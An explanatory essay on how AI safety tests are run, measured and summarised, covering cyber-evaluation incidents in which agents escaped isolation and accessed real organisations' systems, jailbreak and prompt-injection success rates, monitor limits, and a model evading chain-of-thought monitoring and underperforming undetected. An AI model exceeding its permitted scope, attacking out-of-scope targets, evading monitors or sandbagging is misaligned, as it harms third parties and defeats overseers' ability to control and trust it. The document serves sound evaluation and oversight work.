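In a hypothetical test, 20 of 1,000 answers are harmful. An automated grader catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. It agrees with the experts 94.7% of the time, but it flags 65 answers as harmful when only 20 are. A grader that called every answer safe would agree with the experts 98% of the time. The reviewer therefore needs to know what share of the harmful answers the grader catches and what share of the harmless ones it wrongly flags. The sample must contain enough harmful answers to estimate the first share, so testers may have to add some.

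Experts can disagree if the grading instructions are vague. UK AISI typically has people or AI systems answer its questions for two or three rounds, and revises the questions and the grading guidance after each round. People also make mistakes that an automated grader avoids. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. So when a person and an automated grader disagree, somebody should look at the answer again before assuming the person is right.

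A grader may also follow its scoring rule correctly when the rule itself is wrong. Many safeguard tests count refusals, but Anthropic points out that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, and so fail a person who needs support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

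The invented company should do both for T2. An assistant that refuses to write any email mentioning money would get an excellent score on the phishing test, but its users couldn't use it to chase an unpaid invoice. After enough complaints, the company would probably make it refuse less, and the public would then be using a version nobody had tested.

### An environment that differs from its description

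Some of Anthropic's cyber evaluations are break-in exercises like those Shanghai AI Lab ran. The prompts for one set, built by the evaluation company Irregular, said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model did have internet access, and neither company had noticed. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected the access.

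Anthropic's review also missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

Some of the exercises had also stopped working. According to SC Media, the model in the January incident accidentally broke its target, tried eight times to leave the task and, when it couldn't, looked for other ways to finish. In another incident, the intended target shut down after the first 24 hours. A reviewer who saw only a failing score could mistake a broken exercise for a limit on the model's ability.

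Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it acknowledged that Claude's statements did not justify such strong claims about Claude's beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the company also walked back a letter to Congress in which it had blamed the misconfiguration.

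The evidence for the change came partly from rerunning Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points in its transcript. Stronger signs that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when researchers told it unambiguously that the internet was real. The model acted recklessly while professing to believe it was in a simulation, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave better if it thinks it is in a test. Because of Mythos 5's written reasoning, one of Anthropic's newer monitors would have graded the behaviour as causing no real harm, which is a serious kind of grading error.

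OpenAI tried to isolate its models during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, but they got around the controls. The agents, which ran with reduced safeguards, also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already observed internet access that the rules didn't allow. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired and rebuilt an affected service, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier activity was. By 8 July the agents had internet access again. OpenAI did not connect the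 agents with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The evaluation was partly to blame. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have had no known solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents seldom gave up, and some looked for answers on other organisations' systems. OpenAI could have seen before July that its models had failed every attempt at these tasks, and checked whether they were solvable.

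OpenAI asked the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So their analysis offers little independent evidence about why staff didn't act on the warnings in May and June.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI kept running tests on the assumption that the environment was isolated. "This test has no internet access" is a safety claim and needs its own test, carried out before the evaluation and repeated after any repair. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to take several steps:

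- Check the isolation before every evaluation. The model first tries to get out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment, and must stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State what is in and out of scope, as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the isolation fails, whereas "you do not have internet access" becomes false.
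- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

Isolation can't solve the problem for tests that need the internet. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online after its testers deliberately gave it access. For such tests, testers have to rely mainly on a clear scope and live monitoring.

Safeguards can also differ from their description. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) recounts that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, and had to revise its rating of one chemical and biological risk. A reviewer should ask for evidence that each safeguard was running during the test, such as a log of what it blocked.

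For the invented assistant, someone should try to send an email and a payment out of the test environment and confirm that neither gets through. They should also check that the assistant can make an authorised payment to a fictional supplier inside the environment. If the practice bank rejects every payment, all the T1 attacks will fail and the assistant will look secure even if it isn't.

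## Reading the results

Even after a sound test, a reviewer can misread the numbers. These are the invented company's results for its email assistant:

- T1 (the planted email): 3 of 2,400 attempts produced an unauthorised payment. One of the six testers was responsible for all three, the first after 31 hours, and a colleague could repeat the attack.
- T2 (the phishing request): the assistant gave 20 harmful answers to 400 requests.
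- T3 (the assistant exceeding its authority): none of 300 long runs showed a failure.

A reviewer should probably worry about T1, T2 and T3 in almost the reverse order of their percentages, by which T2 looks worst at 5%, T1 looks negligible at 0.125% and T3 looks clean.

### What to count

Testers can describe the same attacks with several measures, and each measure answers a different question.

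| Measure | Question | T1 in the invented launch |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | How often does one try work? | 3 in 2,400 (0.125%) |
| Success per harmful goal | How many of the harms that testers aimed for did they achieve at least once? | 1 of 1 |
| Success per attacker | How many attackers get through with a set amount of effort? | 1 of 5 |
| Time to first success | How much work does an attack take? | 31 hours |
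| Repeatability | Does the attack work again, and for someone else? | Yes |
| Severity | How bad is the result? | A user loses money, possibly many users |

In the table, one in five attackers succeeded. Six people worked on T1, but the table counts only the five who each searched for 40 hours, as planned, because the sixth only repeated whatever worked. The company leaves those repeats out of the 2,400 attempts. One in five is a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) of about 0.5% to 72%.

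Time to first success can mislead when some testers never succeed. The invented company has one time of 31 hours and four of "more than 40 hours". Reporting an average of 31 hours would ignore the four testers who failed, so it is better to list all five results.

Time and cost can also separate systems that have the same success rate. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and told OpenAI's models to take control of part of it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 per success, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluation measured capability with safeguards disabled. No security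 staff responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended, so a real attack on a similar network could take much longer.

The number of successful attacks in a report depends on how severe an attack must be to count. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI first considers how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak makes possible, then how much it degrades the model's abilities, since an attack that leaves the model confused is of little use. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added mitigations for them. A reviewer who reads "none found" should therefore ask how serious a finding had to be to count.

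### Three success rates from one competition

A public competition in March and April 2025 shows how far these measures can diverge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800. The models acted as agents, meaning they could use tools, and were tested in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. Participants tried to make them leak private data, take forbidden actions or break their rules in other ways.

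Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and just over 62,000 succeeded, a rate of 3.4%. The rate was 12.7% when counted by session, in which a participant could try several times. Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers achieved all the target behaviours, so the rate was 100% when counted by harmful goal.

All three figures are correct. A company could use the first to estimate how many attacks will succeed if real attackers behave as the participants did. The third is better for judging whether a determined group can cause a particular harm. A company that wants to look good will be tempted to publish only the first.

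Averages across types of attack can also mislead. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while indirect attacks, which hid instructions in material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. T1 is an indirect attack aimed at a forbidden action and T2 is a direct request, so the invented company should not combine them in one attack success rate.

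A competition's rules also affect the rates it measures. This one offered prizes for the number of successful attacks as well as for speed, so someone who found a method had a reason to keep using it. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have inflated its measured rate. Differences between models' rates therefore partly reflect who attacked them and when.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single query caused a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses.

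This matters for T1 because a real outsider may start with an attack that already works on another company's assistant. The invented testers' 0.125% includes all the hours they spent on attacks that failed. Someone who copies a working attack skips those hours, so their first email could be far more likely to succeed.

### When nothing goes wrong

T3 had no failures in 300 runs. That many runs could easily miss a rare failure, so the result doesn't justify reporting a failure rate of 0%.

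Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of long tasks, and that each run is an independent, random sample of the tasks it will really do. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs are all clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

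p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For T3, it gives 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were above 1%, 300 runs would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. That is slightly different from a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what the company believed before the test.

The invented company expects users to give the assistant 50,000 long tasks a day, so the clean result is compatible with up to about 500 failures a day. There may be far fewer, or none, but the test can't show which. The company would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to five failures a day, and 150,000 to lower it to one.

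A single failure would have raised the limit less than people might expect. The 3 in the formula would become about 4.7, giving T3 an upper limit of 1.6%, or nearly 800 failures a day. The transcript of the failure would matter more than the change in the limit, because someone could read it to find out what went wrong.

Large automated tests can set much lower limits. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding tool and had Astra redo the final step of each in a simulation. A monitor rated misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

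Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Neither model received a level 4 flag. By the rule of three, the upper limit for Astra's rate of level 4 flags is about one in 18,000 tasks. This limit applies only to behaviour the monitor would flag, and the monitor relied on Astra's chain of thought. OpenAI's other tests showed that Astra could sometimes hide misbehaviour from such monitors when told to. OpenAI regards the simulation as better evidence about use inside the company than about use by the public.

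### When an attacker can try again

For attacks, a reviewer needs to know what happens after the first refusal. If each try has an independent chance q of working, an attacker fails k times in a row with a chance of (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q at 0.5% and 200 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts would fail against most attackers who try 200 times. The number of tries depends on the "access" field of the threat model. Someone with a free account and a script can make 200 attempts in an afternoon. An outsider who sends one person 200 strange emails would probably attract attention, but could instead send one email to each of 200 people.

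The formula helps interpret the near-perfect percentages that now appear in system cards. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% for the earlier model to 99.79% for Astra. That gain of about three and a half points cut the share of successful attacks by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. With 200 independent tries, an attacker would still have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, and would almost certainly succeed against the earlier model.

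OpenAI also reports results for repeated attempts, which are easier to interpret. Gray Swan, the security company behind the 2025 competition, tested Astra with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks from its later contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but a company whose assistant makes payments would still want another safeguard behind the model.

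For T2, the 20 harmful answers in 400 requests give a rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If every request had the same independent 5% chance, a user who tried ten phrasings would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and a user who tried 45 would have about a 90% chance.

### Where both formulas fail

The T2 calculation could be badly wrong even though 5% is a decent estimate. A 5% rate could mean that every request has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, or that 20 of the 400 requests always get one and the other 380 never do. In the second case, retrying a failed request never works, but a user who finds one of the 20 can produce as many messages as they like. The company can easily tell the two cases apart by sending each of the 400 requests ten times.

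T1 breaks the assumption of independence in another way, because its testers learned. If success were just luck and the five searchers had made equal numbers of attempts, all three successes would come from the same person only one time in 25. It is much more likely that one tester had worked out an attack by hour 31 and then reused it. The earlier attempts were research, and averaging them with the successes gives a rate that describes no actual attacker, because the chance of success was close to zero until the discovery and then rose to the success rate of the finished attack.

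So the company should measure the finished attack separately. An outsider who emails 1,000 users could expect about 50 payments if the attack works one time in twenty, and 500 if it works half the time. The company's blocking criterion, a repeatable payment within 40 hours, already applies to this result, regardless of the 0.125% figure.

Fixed tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Defences that did well against them have failed against attackers who adapt, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

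Fixed tests can also bias comparisons between models. On a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were bound to do worse, because attacker software had written the prompts to break earlier models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers it trained against, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. That is a sensible precaution, but those prompts still don't change in response to Astra's refusals. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt within the attacker's budget.

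The rule of three assumes random sampling, and the T3 runs are not a random sample of users' tasks. Testers designed them with obstacles that could lead the assistant to overstep. If those obstacles are harder than the ones users will create, the real failure rate is probably lower than the test suggests. If they are easier, the rate could be higher than 1%. If the company ran 30 tasks ten times each, it also learned much less about how the assistant handles the range of users' tasks than it would have from 300 different tasks.

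OpenAI's results suggest that the invented tasks may have been too easy. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra produced an unauthorised transaction in 6.8% of the relevant tests. The rate was 4.3% with instructions on when to ask the user for approval. An assistant with that lower failure rate would complete 300 runs without a failure about twice in a million attempts. Unless the invented company's assistant is much more careful than Astra, the company's tasks must be less demanding than OpenAI's. A reviewer could ask to see five of the company's tasks.

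Evaluation awareness weakens the limit further. If the assistant recognised half the runs as tests, only the other 150 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 2%, or 1,000 failures a day.

### Forecasting rare failures

Recording only whether each test request produced a harmful answer leaves out how likely that answer was. A request that produced no harmful answer may have had a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing one, or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to use these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model handles many more requests than it did in testing.

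A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it will lead the model to produce a particular behaviour, such as a dangerous answer. This probability is tiny for most requests, so the average is a poor guide to the worst case. Jones and colleagues therefore look at the extreme quantiles, meaning the highest probabilities in the sample, and extend their pattern to estimate how high the probabilities would go in a larger number of requests.

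In a simplified, hypothetical example, testers estimate the probability that each of 1,000 requests will elicit a harmful answer. The highest probability is one in a million in a typical batch of ten requests, one in 100,000 in a batch of 100, and one in 10,000 in the full set. It grows tenfold each time the number of requests does. If that continues, the worst of 100,000 requests from users will elicit a harmful answer about once in every 100 attempts, even though the testers may never have seen one.

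Earlier work by Wu and Hilton (2024) forecast only the chance that a model would produce one specific token in response to artificially generated prompts, while Jones and colleagues forecast whole classes of behaviour. Jones and colleagues also cite 2024 research which found that the share of a benchmark's examples on which a jailbreak succeeds grows predictably with the number of attempts, and extrapolation depends on regularities of this kind.

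But small errors in the pattern grow quickly. Suppose that beyond the tested range in the example, the highest probability rises only threefold for each tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have a probability of about one in 1,100, so the original forecast would be too high by a factor of eleven. If the probabilities rise faster than expected, the forecast will be too low, which is more dangerous for a company about to launch. A forecast also assumes that later requests will resemble the tested ones. But attackers look for the requests with the highest probabilities, so they will reach the worst cases long before ordinary users do.

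The invented company could try this approach for T2, where it can sample thousands of short answers. T3 would be much harder, because estimating the elicitation probability of one long task would mean running it many times, and a real failure might depend on a chain of events that no test reproduced. As with the coverage formula, the forecast would also cover only the failures the company had thought to define.

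### Six hours for a jailbreak

The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. OpenAI had released the model with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". That description could still be accurate, since the earlier safeguards may have been even easier to defeat.

There is some evidence that safeguards have become harder to break. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Several hours of expert work may be a real barrier for an amateur, but it is less of one for a criminal group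 with skilled members, who could spend six hours on the task in less than a working day.

Time to first success measures only how long it takes to discover a jailbreak. Once one is published, others can copy it in minutes, so a reviewer should also ask how quickly the developer can notice and block it.

The 6-hour and 31-hour figures also don't show whether GPT-5.5 is safer than the invented assistant. AISI was looking for a universal attack, while the invented testers wanted one kind of payment. The testers' skill and knowledge of the safeguards may also have differed. AISI's times are most useful for comparing systems that the same team has tested under similar conditions.

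OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the finding, but AISI could not verify how well the final configuration worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the version that AISI broke. The final version might have withstood the same team for weeks, or for only an hour longer. A reviewer in that position has good evidence of a weakness but has to rely on the developer's word that it was fixed.

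### What AISI's Astra result does and doesn't support

In September 2026 AISI published a behaviour test it had run on GPT-6 Astra before release. In its simulations, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, and no live systems were involved.

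The setting was far from ordinary use. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and previous attempts had failed. Other language models generated the responses to its actions. AISI had good reason to choose this setting because it based the test on recent real incidents. But the 29.2% rate applies to this kind of exercise and doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack somebody during routine work.

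The system card also reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when AISI more explicitly disallowed internet access. A reviewer should ask whether the 29.2% and 12% figures came from the same exercises and used the same definition of a completed attack before treating either as the model's rate.

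The number of runs also matters. Fourteen attacks in 48 runs would give 29.2%, and three in 48 would give 6.3%. With so few runs, the 95% interval for Astra's rate would be about 17% to 44%. The same percentages from 480 runs per model would be much stronger evidence of a difference.

Clear instructions cut the attack rate about thirtyfold, to two in 500, though the 95% interval reaches 1.4%. Even two in 500 would mean repeated attacks for someone who runs thousands of such exercises, unless other safeguards stopped them.

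Without its classifiers, the model sometimes attacks out-of-scope targets, so safety in this kind of work depends heavily on the safeguards around it. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary. The test did not measure how often those safeguards would succeed, so the result does not show that the public product attacks in 29.2% of such exercises, or that it never does.

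The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol needs the same caution. OpenAI placed a honeypot, or tempting target, next to some very hard cyber tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra therefore behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test but worse in AISI's. This may be because OpenAI planted two services close to the assigned task, while the model in AISI's test could reach open-source projects on a simulated internet. Neither result shows which model is better aligned in general. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its card to stress that observing no failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings.

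Astra may also have attacked because it suspected it was in a simulation. It often considered this possibility in its chain of thought and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI has not settled this, but it has seen similar behaviour from other models on the live internet. AISI reported that in its own incident, which it disclosed in August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. None were Astra's, but they make it harder to dismiss the Astra result as an artefact of simulation.

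One result from AISI's test bears directly on T3. Astra asked for permission in 81% of samples and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases having recognised them as automated. The invented assistant will also work while its user is asleep or in a meeting, so the company's 300 clean runs are weaker evidence if a tester was always available to answer the assistant's questions. A reviewer should ask how many of those runs included an out-of-office reply.

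## Writing the summary that reviewers read

The invented company's testers worked for 400 hours and recorded 3,100 distinct results. The people deciding whether to launch will probably read a one-page summary of them. Its writer must leave out nearly everything, and the details that are easiest to cut are often the ones reviewers need.

Writers usually cut the denominators first. "Three successful attacks" is shorter than "three in 2,400 attempts, all by one of five testers who each searched for 40 hours", but without the longer version a reviewer can't tell a rare failure from a short test. Writers also leave out failed fixes, because they seem out of date by the time the summary is written. Suppose developers block an attack, a tester rewords it and gets through again, and the developers need two more tries to stop it. "Found and fixed" would be true, but a reviewer who knew about the failed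 fixes would expect another rewording to work.

Threats outside the scope produce no results, so they appear in the summary only if the author deliberately lists them. Authors also tend to leave out disagreement. If four testers think the T3 tasks (in which the assistant might exceed its authority) were adequate and one thinks they were far too easy, the author will be tempted to write that the team found them adequate. It is also easy to forget to state which version was tested. An author who writes "the assistant" may mean a near-final version whose mail filter changed a week later.

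None of this requires dishonesty, because an author who only wants to be brief will make the same cuts.

### Two summaries of one test

The invented company could summarize its results in very different ways. One author leads with a percentage:

> The assistant resisted 99.9% of testers' 2,400 attempts to trigger an unauthorised payment by email. It also handled 95% of phishing requests safely and stayed within its authority in every long task.

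Another author, with the same data, leads with the payment:

> After 31 hours, one of six testers found a repeatable way to trigger an unauthorised payment by planting instructions in an email. This meets the blocking criterion, and the weakness has not been fixed. The assistant gave harmful answers to 20 of 400 phishing requests. Testers saw no failures in 300 long tasks, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%.

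A reviewer who reads the percentage summary will probably ask whether 99.9% is high enough. Because it sounds high, the natural decision is to launch and keep improving. The summary omits that the remaining 0.1% is a single working attack, and that the company had decided in advance to stop the release over exactly this result. A reviewer who reads the payment summary will ask how the attack works and whether anyone can fix it before launch.

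Another 2,400 weak attacks would have raised the percentage from 99.88% to 99.94% without making any user safer. The FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, makes a related point in its 2026 cybersecurity guidance. A manufacturer may reasonably accept the risk of a software fault that hospital workers set off only occasionally. But an attacker could look for a way to trigger it continuously, so its frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to the danger.

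The payment summary also has faults. "One of six" includes the person who only repeated attacks, so it should be "one of five". It also omits that four testers failed after 40 hours each, and a vivid account of one success can influence reviewers more than it should. Still, a reviewer who reads about a stolen payment will ask for details and soon learn all this, while one who reads "99.9%" has little reason to ask.

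### What to include, and in what order

A better summary still fits on a page.

| Part of the summary | Entry for the invented launch |
|---|---|
| Claim to be decided | The assistant is safe enough to release to 200,000 users with its planned safeguards. The results do not support this. |
| Threats tested and excluded | Tested: planted email (T1), phishing request (T2), exceeded authority (T3). Excluded: insider tampering, because the security team tests staff access separately. |
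| Version and safeguards | Launch candidate, with all planned safeguards on |
| Testers and effort | T1: five testers for 40 hours each, plus 20 hours of repeats by a sixth. T2: 60 hours. T3: 120 hours. |
| Results with uncertainty | T1: one tester in five succeeded, after 31 hours (95% interval 0.5% to 72%). T2: 20 of 400 requests (3% to 8%). T3: 0 of 300 runs (up to 1%). |
| Open findings | The T1 attack still works and meets the blocking criterion. |
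| Fixes and retests | None yet |
| Dissent | One tester thinks the T3 tasks were too easy to support any claim about users' tasks. |
| What would change the conclusion | A repaired version that withstands both the known attack and new 40-hour attempts |

The claim comes first in the summary because a reviewer can't judge the evidence without it. Three hundred clean runs might justify a trial with fifty users, but they are weak support for a release to 200,000.

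Government AI institutes that belong to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation have published similar advice. Canada's contribution is ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the government department that houses the Canadian institute. It covers all kinds of evaluation and asks evaluators to share at least five things:

- The purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it applies to. A test that puts each question to a model once, for example, doesn't represent a user who rephrases it hundreds of times.
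- The method, including who or what graded the answers and how far people checked any automated grading.
- The version of the model or system, with its settings.
- Limitations and statistical uncertainty. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 isn't necessarily better.
- Possible conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

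The invented summary has no entry for conflicts of interest. It should have one beside the testers' hours, since a reviewer would want to know whether the person who built the mail filter also tested it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much more detailed standard for one field, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, how testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a full point. For example, a developer must at least state which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get past them. For full credit, it must also describe how much effort they made,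 for instance in hours.

McCaslin's group wrote the standard for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and warns that it isn't sufficient for red teaming. The standard also measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test.

The criteria on interpretation are probably the most useful for a release review. Developers have to explain what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and say whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible outsider. They also have to report how long staff had to consider the results before deployment, which the invented summary should include too. They must describe notable disagreements or state that there were none, so the author has to ask whether anyone disagreed. In the standard's fictional example, three of eight team members dissent, and the report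 gives each person's objection and explains how the company dealt with it.

Full credit also requires developers to explain how much each piece of evidence contributed to their conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows why this matters. Anthropic had concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model's scores on most of the relevant tests were too close to the maximum to be informative, so the conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Those staff may well have been right, but a reviewer should weigh a survey of 16 colleagues differently from test scores.

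### The medical-device comparison

Medical device makers face a similar problem when they apply to sell a device that attackers could tamper with. The FDA recommends that they submit reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to find and exploit weaknesses in the product. Each report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. The guidance isn't binding, but a separate law imposes cybersecurity requirements on devices that can connect to the internet.

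These five elements closely match the middle of the invented summary. The FDA's list leaves out dissent and what would change the conclusion, but the FDA is stricter about two other things.

Manufacturers should hand over the original report from any outside tester, not only their own account of it. An AI company could do the same by attaching the testers' report to its summary. Few reviewers would read the whole report, but a summary author who knows they could is less likely to replace "repeatable payment" with "edge case".

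The FDA also asks for a reason for every finding that the manufacturer won't fix or will fix later. For later fixes, it asks for a plan stating which weaknesses the update will address, when it will come out, whether devices sold in the meantime will get it, and how long it will take to reach them. If the invented company proposed to launch now and repair T1 afterwards, its reviewers could ask for the same kind of plan. A developer that lets people download its model couldn't promise that the update would reach every copy.

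Manufacturers should also track the share of known weaknesses they have fixed and how long the fixes took. These figures would help a reviewer judge a promise to fix something after launch. For example, if the last three fixes promised as quick took four months each, the summary should include that.

### What published system cards leave out

Companies rarely publish the summaries that their reviewers read, but system cards give some idea of how developers report their tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write.

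Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any card. No card included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete results that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Scores for individual tests were lower than these combined figures suggest. For any single test, the Gemini card at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the other two cards met no more than 11.

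The omissions could change how readers understood the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether the improvement was worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. On one of these tests, the experts had answered a harder version.

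OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, using a format with one correct answer per question. This suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder format in which the model had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but the case shows that a detail most authors would cut can change the conclusion. Ryan reports that Anthropic has since warned that seemingly minor choices, such as the order of the answer options, can change a result.

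The study is small and covers one type of test in one area of risk. The three cards it examined were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers' reports were probably worse. They also predate STREAM, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting is becoming more detailed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a more recent example and closer in length to what a busy reviewer might read. It presents the safety case for GPT-6 Astra to the public in seven points. The overview describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't report how many attacks testers tried or how long they spent. Readers have to open the full system card for figures such as the success rate over 15 attempts.

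Most of the overview compares Astra with its predecessor. Anthropic acknowledges that when it makes such comparisons itself, they mean the new model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A release review has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, which it may not be even if it is much safer than its predecessor.

OpenAI does deserve credit for including the fifth point, which is unfavourable. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI could have left this only in the system card, where fewer people would have seen it.

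### How much to publish

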